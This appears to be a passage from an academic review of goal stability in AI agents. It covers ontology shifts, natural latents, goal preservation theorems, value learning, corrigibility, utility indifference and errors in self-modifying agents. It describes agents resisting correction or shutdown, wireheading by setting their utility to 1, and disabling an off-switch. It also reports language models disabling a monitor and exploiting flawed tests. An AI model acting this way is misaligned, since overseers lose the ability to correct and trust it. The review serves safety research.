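De Blanc assumes that the agent adopts the new model. One objection is that the agent never will if its designers express both its prior (its initial probabilities) and its utility function in terms of one model. Such a prior gives zero probability to every other kind of world, and ordinary updating can't raise a probability from zero.

*Ontology identification* gives the example of AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. It has to explain the results of quantum experiments in terms of those atoms. The simplest explanation available is an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent's utility function, which values diamond, still applies without translation, but the agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe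 outside the imaginary computer. It's hard to guess what it would do to the carbon around it. An agent that believed in quantum universes but was indifferent to everything in them would behave in exactly the same way.

This argument depends on the agent having enough computing power to find the giant computer hypothesis and use it. A bounded agent has considered only a few models, and perhaps none of them can explain what it has just seen. If so, it needs a way to choose a new model, and ordinary updating doesn't provide one because it would have to divide by zero.

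Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, fill this gap with a conditional probability system. This specifies what the agent would believe given any set of models, including sets to which it currently gives zero probability. Their example is a governor in colonial India who wants fewer cobras and considers paying a bounty for dead ones. The number of snakes can be 0, 1 or 2, and his utility is

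UTIL = −2 × snakes − (bounty × hunting)

where "bounty" and "hunting" are each 1 or 0. He is certain that a bounty will make people hunt and that hunting will bring the snakes down from 1 to 0. So he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and he pays. But people start to breed cobras for the money, and some of the snakes escape. The number of snakes goes up to 2, and his utility is −5. His model had given this no chance of happening. He drops it for one that includes breeding, and he withdraws the bounty.

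The governor shows that an agent can abandon a model it was certain of and still reason coherently. A defender of the objection could reply that he never left his true model, since his new beliefs come from a list of possible models and a rule that were both fixed from the start. However, Halpern and colleagues treat the rule as an analyst's description of what he will do after a surprise, which he need not anticipate. The objection is therefore sound for an agent with unlimited computation whose prior can imitate any evidence, but weak for a bounded agent, which replaces its models and so needs a way to carry its goal from one to the next.

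A bounded agent may often need to reconnect its goal to a new model of the world. As *Ontology identification* points out, such an agent would represent the world at several levels, using wings to model an aeroplane and atoms to model chemistry. If its goal concerns diamonds, adopting a more efficient way of representing them could break the connection between the goal and the model long before the agent discovered any new physics.

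### Quantities that any good model contains

A designer can also describe the valued thing so that the agent can find it again in whatever model it learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to recognise both John Smith and health in a model it built itself. The paper notes that a description may match nothing in the learned model, so a designer who uses one is making an assumption about the world.

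Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about which quantities are safe to rely on. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent he uses. Each latent has to satisfy a condition called mediation, and Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy:

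- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λ is a natural latent. This is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If each of them determines Λ, then Λ is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it too. The condition is also necessary. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since being told X₁ again adds nothing about X₂ for someone who already knows X₁. He can also use X₂. Alice's guarantee covers both choices only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

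This helps the agent that wanted a certain temperature. In a container of gas that has settled down, measuring any reasonably large chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, learning the details of one chunk barely helps us predict those of a distant one. So temperature is approximately a natural latent. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about two such chunks as its old model and explains how they are related, the agent can recover the temperature from the quantum model, even if atoms don't appear anywhere in it. The theorem shows that this is possible but doesn't provide a method.

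The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

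Now suppose Alice's goal depends on whether the coin's bias is between 0.500 and 0.501. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias only to within roughly 0.03, so the exact bias isn't redundant. Bob could use the record of the first batch as his latent and predict the flips as well as Alice does, but nobody could recover the exact bias from his model. Bob might use a model that includes the bias, but Alice can't count on it. She could collect far more data, since a million flips in each batch would narrow the range to about 0.001. Otherwise she has to settle for a substitute, such as the bias that best fits the flips, which would be a slightly different goal if she pursued it for its own sake.

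Some observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two marshes usually flood in the same years, but every combination of flooded and dry sometimes happens. Then the state of one marsh never determines the state of the other, so no varying quantity can satisfy redundancy. A constant satisfies redundancy trivially but doesn't explain why the marshes tend to flood together.

The theorem also requires the two models to agree on the observations in question, and in the corridor they don't. Three steps right from the left end bring the agent to the right end in the old model but leave it one cell short in the new one. The guarantee can therefore cover only the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that shared concepts are common, such as babies learning new words from a handful of examples. This is encouraging for goals about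 bicycles or temperature, but it is weaker evidence for goals about what makes someone a person, because people who share a language still disagree about particular cases.

### New outcomes alongside the old ones

Economists have studied an easier version of the problem, in which the agent keeps everything in its old model and discovers something new. Karni and Vierø (2010) call this growing awareness in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Columbus, for example, could weigh the chance of reaching India against the chance of sinking, but he couldn't have included discovering a new continent among the outcomes.

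In their model, a state of the world specifies which outcome each available act would lead to. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are nine states, the original four and five new ones. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state divides into two according to which outcome the new act would lead to.

The agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery. Karni and Vierø add two axioms that connect its earlier and later preferences. Under "invariant risk preferences", the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes as it did before. Under "awareness consistency", if two acts differ only in the old states, discovering a new outcome doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. They prove that the agent then assigns the old outcomes the same utilities as before, and that the relative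 probabilities of the old states don't change.

Suppose the four old states had probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the agent now gives the five new states a total of 20 per cent. The old probabilities fall to 32, 24, 16 and 8 per cent, so the most likely old state is still four times as likely as the least likely one. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because the agent adds states and scales down the old ones, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating it rules out some states and scales up the rest. If the two old outcomes had utilities of 0 and 1, they keep them. The third outcome can have any utility, and the theorem doesn't determine how much probability the new states get.

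The agent has added to its goal without revising the part it already had. When the discovery is a new act, the translation is also trivial, because each new state belongs to exactly one old state, unlike the middle cell of the corridor. This works because the theory assumes that old outcomes keep their meaning. But when the agent learned about carbon-14, the single outcome "a gram of diamond" became two, and the axioms don't determine how the agent should value each one.

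Later work relaxes or questions the part about beliefs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the Bayesian advice to leave unaffected beliefs alone can be extended to new concepts. One could ask the same about values. A child who has seen animals only in books and zoos may prefer the zoo. After seeing wild deer, she may find the zoo depressing and prefer the books. The axiom of invariant risk preferences rules out this reversal, since both outcomes were already available to her before she saw the deer.

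### Keeping utility in the model as a variable

Halpern and colleagues provide continuity differently, by making UTIL one of the variables in the causal model, alongside the snakes and the bounty. UTIL remains in whichever model the agent adopts, so the agent always has something to maximise. The governor can even keep the same equation for UTIL, because his new model still includes snakes.

In another of their examples, the agent's models disagree about the equation for UTIL itself. She can choose left or right, and each choice yields a utility of either 1 or 0. In one model, right yields 1 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent. The other model reverses these figures. In reality, both yield 1 half the time. If she keeps choosing right, she gets 1 half the time, which fits the model in which left is better, so she switches to left. Left then yields 1 half the time, which fits the model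 in which right is better, so she switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Someone watching her might conclude that her goals are unstable, when only her beliefs about what produces utility have changed.

A permanent UTIL variable doesn't determine what the agent's goal is about after its model changes. If the snakes disappeared from the governor's model the way atoms disappear from quantum physics, he would need a new equation for UTIL. Halpern and colleagues suggest it is reasonable to assume that the agent observes her own utility after each action. She could then learn the equation from experience, but UTIL would work like a reward signal, and she would have a reason to tamper with it. If she can't observe her utility, she has to derive the new equation from her old goal, which is the problem de Blanc started with.

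They also consider an agent who suspects that she will be surprised but can't say by what. She gives each action a probability ξ of producing something none of her models can explain. She puts a single value v\* on such a discovery, which she has to guess because she can't describe what she might find. The action's value is then ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × its value if no surprise occurs. With a 10 per cent chance of a surprise, a v\* of 30 and an ordinary value of 10, the action is worth 12, so she prefers it to a safe action worth 11. In the model, her guess and her later experience are on the same scale, since UTIL persists through the change. If the discovery might also change what she wants, she has to decide whether to value it by her present goal or by the one she would have afterwards.

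## When will a utility maximiser refuse to change its goal?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro assumes that an agent judges any change to its goal by its current goal. He concludes that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By its original standard, this is worse than losing interest in books, because the agent now works against what it wanted. A change of goal also affects everything the agent does afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves carefully before rewriting anything, and to state their goals clearly for the later versions that will rewrite themselves further.

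*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the reasoning with a machine that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Since the machine hasn't changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Wanting paperclips will usually produce more of them, so the machine keeps its goal. A thumbtack maximiser would keep its own goal for the same reason.

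### Actions that choose the next utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn this argument into a set of theorems. In their model, every action combines a world action, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The usual model has only world actions. The agent can always choose to keep its current policy or utility function. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent sums these scores with a discount factor γ, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

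One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is a reward that depends on making legal moves and winning. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type commands instead of moves, and one command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they would value this command:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
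- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but overlooks how modifying itself would affect its later choices. It expects to go on following its current policy.
- A realistic agent also judges by its current utility function, and it foresees that its later choices will come from the new policy.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ is 0.9, careful play earns 0.6 per step on average, and careless play earns 0.1. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to play carefully. Suppose also that the agent can make one last careful move as it enters the command.

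| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 |

Theorem 14 generalises the result for the hedonistic agent. A policy that always sets utility to 1 has a hedonistic value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever actions the agent takes in the world. The agent may therefore play terrible chess. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and may be hard to stop. It may instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which would happen.

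By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a modification they make at one point. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid the modification. The danger is that it will change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer, since the crash changes how the rover acts from then on.

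### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The realistic agent starts with utility function u₁ and policy π₁. According to Theorem 16, if π₁ is optimal on the realistic calculation, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by u₁, as those π₁ would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers handing over to a policy π′ that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent could instead make the same chess move and keep π₁, which would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so keeping π₁ has higher expected utility. Handing over to π′ therefore isn't optimal, and the agent won't do it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

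The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so π′ may contain bad instructions for situations that will never arise. It also allows harmless modifications, such as rewriting the agent's program to find the same moves faster. The agent could also adopt a utility function that halves every score, because this changes none of its choices. The agent therefore protects how well its future actions score under u₁, but it can let the formula change.

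Bill Hibbard (2012) showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but may still damage itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent, regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent performs well nearly by definition, since they measure performance by expected u₁-utility, taking self-modification into account, and the agent maximises that quantity. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative, because all three maximise an expected total of utilities but only the realistic agent reliably protects its goal. Omohundro's argument therefore needs two further premises, that the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and that it judges them by its current utility function.

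### When changing the goal serves the goal

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises exactly, which no bounded agent does, and that it knows what each modification would do to it. Everitt and colleagues would like to replace the second assumption by letting the agent learn these effects. They also deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by assuming that it can make any modification at any time, because if such an agent declines to change its goal, one with fewer opportunities will too.

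Another assumption is modification-independence, which means that the utility function doesn't reward or penalise a modification itself, and that the agent's observations don't depend on which modifications it has made. In effect, this assumes that nobody else can see the agent's inner workings.

Omohundro describes three cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function, all of which depend on the function being physically stored in the world. In the strangest case, the agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero, so it gains utility by overwriting the function with zero. In another, the utility function is so large that the agent saves memory by deleting parts it never expects to use. Theorem 16 would permit this deletion, but an agent in the model has no reason to do it because storage uses no resources.

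In the remaining, more realistic case, an agent might add a term to its utility function that values revenge, even when it sets back the agent's other goals, and show the new function to its opponents to deter them from attacking.

Miller and colleagues apply the same idea to promises. An AI would benefit if Alice treated it nicely, so it promises her a reward for doing so. Suppose her cooperation adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has cooperated, the AI gets a utility of 10 from breaking its promise but only 7 from keeping it. Alice can work this out, so she doesn't cooperate, and the AI gets nothing.

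Now suppose the AI adds a penalty of 5 for breaking its word and can prove the change to Alice. Breaking the promise would now be worth only 5, so the AI will pay Alice, and she therefore cooperates. The AI ends up with 7 instead of 0 by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues conclude that a rational AI should change its utility function exactly when it expects to do better by its current one. This usually requires other agents whose behaviour matters to the AI and who can at least partly observe its utility function.

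After Alice has cooperated, the AI would use its new function to decide whether to delete the penalty, and that function gives it a reason to keep its word. Omohundro's argument now applies to the new goal, so the AI would try to preserve it. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser that has come to care about people even searches its own code for any hidden mechanism that would restore its old goal.

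How much an agent will change its goal depends on its situation. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal, whereas AIs in fierce competition might give up nearly all of theirs to survive. Besides changing their goals, agents have other ways to make their promises believable. Miller and colleagues note that a reputation for honesty can help in repeated dealings, though not when the gain from cheating once is large enough.

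### Learning a goal without changing it

Goal preservation is a problem for designers who write the wrong utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. One way round this is value learning, an approach that they trace to Daniel Dewey (2011). The designers give the agent several candidate utility functions uᵢ and a fixed rule for using evidence to decide which is correct. The agent then maximises the expected value of

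U(h) = Σ P(uᵢ | h) × uᵢ(h)

where h is its complete history and P(uᵢ | h) is the probability that uᵢ is the correct function, given everything in that history. The probabilities change as the agent learns, but U doesn't.

Suppose a gardening robot doesn't know whether its owner wants her hedge trimmed or left wild for the birds, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she wants it trimmed. It scores 1 for doing what she wants and 0 otherwise. Trimming without asking has an expected score of 0.6. Asking first raises that to 1, minus a small penalty for bothering her, so the robot asks.

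A small change in the design reverses this. Suppose the robot's utility function consists of its current estimates, 0.6 for a trimmed hedge and 0.4 for a wild one, and its software replaces the function whenever the owner says something new. A realistic robot judges by the function it has now. Trimming the hedge immediately scores 0.6. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will trim the hedge and a 40 per cent chance that it will leave it wild, which gives

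0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

This robot would prefer not to learn the answer, and would switch off its own learning if it could. Everitt and colleagues warn of this, citing Nate Soares (2015).

The two robots start with the same information and would respond to the owner's answer in the same way. But the first treats her answer as evidence about a goal it already has, while the second treats it as a new goal.

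Even the first design works only if the evidence is about something the robot can't change. Suppose the robot scores well for doing whatever the owner says at the end of the day that she wants, and trimming is hard work. It can then get a good score with less work by persuading her to want the hedge left untrimmed.

A related model, the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), applies value learning to shutdown. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows whether the plan is good or bad and will switch the robot off if it is bad, leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 6, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

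Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that this result requires an AI that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and that it can fail when information is incomplete. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working also fades as it learns. Once the robot is certain that the plan is good, it learns nothing from the owner's decision, and if she sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it does better by disabling the switch.

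The list of candidates and the rule for reading evidence stay fixed. If the owner wants something that isn't on the list, or the rule treats her jokes as orders, the robot will resist attempts to correct the list or the rule, just as an ordinary maximiser resists changes to its goal.

### Compensating the agent for a change

Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. In Hudson's summary, they require the agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, to neither prevent nor cause the press, to ensure that any new agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal.

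To illustrate the difficulty, Hudson describes an agent that moves around a grid. To reach its target, it has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. An ordinary maximiser goes straight to the target and ignores any request. If the designers forbid it to refuse, it makes a detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger a request.

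Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the request. Suppose a robot expects 50 points from continuing with its present goal and only 20 from the goal it would have after a correction. The correction costs it 30 points, so it would give up as much as 30 to prevent one. If the designers added a bonus of 40 for being corrected, it would gain 10 by provoking them. Under utility indifference, the bonus is

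expected utility under the old goal − expected utility under the new goal

which here is 30, so the robot expects 50 either way. The bonus is a term in the robot's utility function, and it has to follow the robot's prospects. If the robot later expects 80 from its old goal, the bonus rises to 60.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a correction of this kind in a simulated toy universe where the agent can lobby people to press the button earlier or later. The agent lobbies only when the correction is absent. More complicated versions of the universe require further measures, and the paper proves that an agent with these measures is corrigible in a large set of universes, though not in all of them.

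An agent compensated for being shut down may still avoid the shutdown button, depending on when the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the utility it would expect from continuing once it has reached the button. If that utility is 5 and a path that avoids the button leads to 8, the agent takes that path. It may also turn itself into an agent that has no button. It goes to the button and lets people shut it down only if avoiding the button would lower its utility enough. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

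The subtraction in the formula causes a subtler failure. Suppose our robot could raise its prospects under the new goal from 20 to 28 by preparing for it. The bonus would fall from 30 to 22, leaving the robot's total at 50, so it won't use any resources to prepare. For the same reason, it has no incentive to keep the button working or to build helpers that obey it.

*Human Control* (2023) describes a partial remedy called causal indifference, due to Jessica Taylor (2016). The agent evaluates each plan as if the instruction were set from outside and its own actions could not influence it. Suppose it plans for an even chance of a correction, and preparing loses it 1 point but gains it 8 if the correction comes. The average gain of 4 outweighs the 1 point lost, so it prepares. It also avoids building agents that would resist correction. But it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed,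 so they may not realise that a correction is necessary.

Hudson instead lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. The agent scores each action by how well it would do under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the tile triggers a shutdown half the time, the detour to the button subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

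| Plan | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes directly to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal. The main exception is goals that place value on the agent's own goals. As long as nobody requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under its original goal, assuming people treat it the same way.

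This doesn't contradict Theorem 16. Hudson sets the discount factor to 0, so the agent cares only about the score for its current choice, which it receives before acting on that choice. Predictions about the future affect the score, but the agent doesn't care what its later self does. Everitt and colleagues assume a discount factor above 0, which gives their agent a reason to protect its later choices.

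Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and they learned that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed them planning to do so. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described Hudson's version of the goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, although they still exploited the tests about as often. So the models can follow a description of such a goal. Hudson expects training to instil it more robustly but hasn't tested this on language models.

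Under this method, nothing in the new goal discourages the agent from blocking updates in ways other than refusing them, if it can do so without sacrificing anything. Hudson's extension to agents that build other agents assumes a known list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents.

### Is the goal sealed off from the rest of the mind?

All of this assumes that an agent would be making a mistake by abandoning its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies this. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals, but an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has to take the means to it. So, according to the paper, abandoning the goal does not violate instrumental rationality.

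Whether or not changing its goal would be irrational, a utility maximiser will usually refuse to do so. It chooses today's action by using today's utility function to score the effects on the whole future, and abandoning its goal usually scores low. The conclusion is weaker for agents in general. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that instrumental rationality gives even an agent with randomly selected desires a bias towards preserving them, but this doesn't amount to a refusal to change.

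A deeper objection is that minds need not work like utility maximisers. In a 2022 essay, the blogger nostalgebraist uses the name "wrapper-mind" for an agent with a fixed goal that directs all its reasoning but can't be changed by that reasoning. People can think about their final goals with the same abilities they use for everything else, and they sometimes change those goals as a result.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes a similar case in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) summarises and answers it. Totschnig thinks that writers on AI presuppose a final goal that can't change, but that a fully autonomous agent could revise its goals in light of its values. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that couldn't rethink what a paperclip is, for instance by considering what paperclips are for.

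Dennis also finds this hard to imagine but doubts that the difficulty proves such a machine impossible. She describes an agent that makes paperclips because this serves humanity. Once it judges that there are enough, it makes something else. Its final goal is still to serve humanity, though many people would say that it had changed its goal. Rethinking what a paperclip is might likewise be goal translation, which leaves open whether the agent has revised anything.

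One can also reply that the preservation argument doesn't require a goal that the agent is unable to change. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can overwrite its utility function at any step with a single action, and the realistic agent declines to. However, an agent in this model can acquire a new goal only through an action it evaluates beforehand. The birdwatcher came to care about the marsh by spending a summer there, without ever deciding to care about it.

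A defender of the argument could say that a realistic birdwatcher would have foreseen this. Judged by her list, a summer that ends her interest in it is a disaster, so she would have stayed at home or found a way to protect herself from the marsh. On this view, an agent that starts with a goal open to change will protect that goal from change once it understands its own mind well enough.

This is a good reply if she already has a definite utility function that controls the decision. If her aims are vague or compete with one another, there may be no single standard by which the summer is a disaster. She may also want her interests to be able to grow, and so could go even though she foresees the change. That is a preference about her own future goals, which modification-independence excludes from the model. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect goal preservation in an agent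 that already maximises a utility function about the outside world, but little reason to expect every intelligent agent to become one. Dennis adds that even an agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might do so by accident, because its world model is imperfect.

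## Does goal preservation survive when the agent makes mistakes?

Dennis worries about agents with imperfect world models, but an agent can also fall short of the perfect optimiser in Theorem 16 in other ways. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, add several kinds of imperfection to the same model of self-modification. They find that slightly wrong beliefs do only limited damage, but slightly careless choices are more dangerous because the agent may replace itself with successors that achieve nothing.

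### Careless choices and wrong information

An ε-optimiser chooses well but not perfectly. In any situation, its expected utility is at most ε below the best it could get, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Three other agents optimise perfectly but use information that is slightly wrong:

- A misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent has probabilities for its next observation that are off by up to ε.
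- An impatient agent has a discount factor below the correct one.

As before, the most utility an agent can get from any step onwards is 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues measure the loss at step t by comparing the most the agent could get from then on with what it will actually get. They don't discount this loss for the steps that have already passed, so a loss at step 50 counts as much as an equal loss at step 1.

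With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and the upper limits on the loss are as follows.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless choices | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

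The limit for careless choices starts far below the other two and grows by a ninth at every step. At step 67 it reaches 10, which means the agent may get nothing from then on.

### Why careless choices compound

To prove this, let δ be the expected loss at step t. Discounted to step 1, that loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. An agent that starts as an ε-optimiser loses at most ε at step 1, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the maximum total discounted utility.

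A disaster far in the future therefore barely lowers the utility an agent calculates today, and an agent that overlooks tiny losses can overlook the disaster. Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes close to the limit. Suppose a robot scores 1 for every step on which it pumps water into a marsh. Each version pumps for one step and installs the next, until version 67 switches the pump off and no later version switches it back on. Measured from step 1, this plan loses 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, so version 1 is an ε-optimiser. Measured from step 67, the loss is 10.

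Version 1 is still a good program at step 67. If someone reinstalled it then, it would pump for another 66 steps. An ε-optimiser that can't rewrite itself has to stay within ε of the best in every situation, including those at step 67. In this example, only version 1 meets that standard, and it is no longer running. Tětek and colleagues also prove that going back to the first version never loses more than ε, so one possible safeguard is for someone to reinstall version 1 every twenty steps, provided that the robot can't prevent it.

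Making the robot more accurate helps surprisingly little. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the total loss only from step 67 to step 89. Making the robot more patient helps more, since with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit doesn't reach its maximum, now 100, until step 918. With ε = 0, there is no loss at any step, as in Theorem 16.

The limit holds on average, and an unlucky agent can do much worse. In another example, the agent's first observation is α with probability ε(1 − γ), here 0.001, and otherwise β. If its next action is a, it gets a utility of 1 at every later step, and if it is b, it gets 0. The agent rewrites itself so that it will choose b after α and a after β. Counted from step 1, this loses 9 if the agent sees α, but only 0.009 on average, so the agent is still an ε-optimiser. One time in a thousand, it loses everything from step 2 onwards. (The paper prints the two actions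 the other way round, which would make the loss almost certain.)

### Why wrong information doesn't

A misaligned agent perfectly maximises the wrong utility function. Theorem 16 applies to that function, so the agent preserves a slightly wrong goal as reliably as it would a correct one. It loses value because it may overrate one policy by ε per step and underrate another by as much. Suppose pumping at full speed is really worth 1 per step and pumping at half speed is worth 0.98, but the robot values both at 0.99. It may choose half speed forever, which loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

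An ignorant robot might believe that half speed and full speed each have a 1 per cent chance per step of permanently burning out the pump. If half speed is actually safe and full speed has a 2 per cent chance, the robot may still choose full speed. Assuming the pump works on the first step, that choice loses about 1.5 of the possible 10.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, as the impatient agent shows. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It can choose either a utility of 1 for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 forever afterwards. The first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8 under the agent's own discount factor, so it takes the first. Under the correct factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent would never want to change its discount factor, and it will keep making the same kind of choice.

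### How far to trust the result

The growing loss matters only if the discount factor isn't the agent's true preference. If the robot really cares that little about the distant future, version 1 lost 0.0096 by its own values and made no serious mistake. Tětek and colleagues accept this, but they are worried about designers who care about step 67 as much as step 1 but add a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation. I think designers discount for this reason often enough to make the result important.

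The result is also a worst case. Every version in the pump example errs in the same direction, and real mistakes might not. Tětek and colleagues tested this for wrong information. If the utility function is too high or too low by ε at random, the expected loss in one simple environment is still ε/(2(1 − γ)). In our numbers that is 0.05, a quarter of the maximum loss of 0.2. They have no such result for careless choices and leave open whether random slips would also add up over many rewrites.

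The model keeps Everitt and colleagues' assumption of unlimited self-modification. An agent with less control over itself can't lose more than the limit, but it may lose much less. The paper's defense is that small powers of self-modification could add up to almost unlimited ones over a long period. The model also separates the agent from its environment and treats self-modification as a special kind of action. For an agent that is part of the world, it isn't clear which actions count as self-modification. For example, moving house changes how a person acts later, but few people would call it self-modification.

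An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to modify itself, but it could make the same mistakes when reasoning about them. Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether this knowledge would make the agent more reluctant.

Calling a utility function wrong presupposes a correct one. Tětek and colleagues take this to be the function that describes what humans want. The birdwatcher who came to care about the marsh has no such outside standard, so we can't call either her old list or her new concern an error of size ε. The theorem about careless choices avoids this problem because it can use the agent's own first utility function as the standard. But it only shows how badly later versions may serve that function, and not whether version 67 has a new goal or is just broken.

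Self-modification can also do damage without any discounting. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study changes that each look good by the agent's utility function. If such changes can expand without limit the range of patterns its models can fit, the agent may lose the ability to learn tasks it could learn before, because no fixed amount of data is then enough to rule out the bad models. Wang et al. suggest accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data and keeps that range under a fixed cap. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes another kind of drift, in which an agent keeps the same goals but improves its score on a proxy while its score on the real objective falls.

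### Trusting a successor that is cleverer than you

The pump robot could in principle have found the fault by simulating version 67. An agent can't do this with a cleverer successor, because it would have to be just as clever to predict the successor's every choice.

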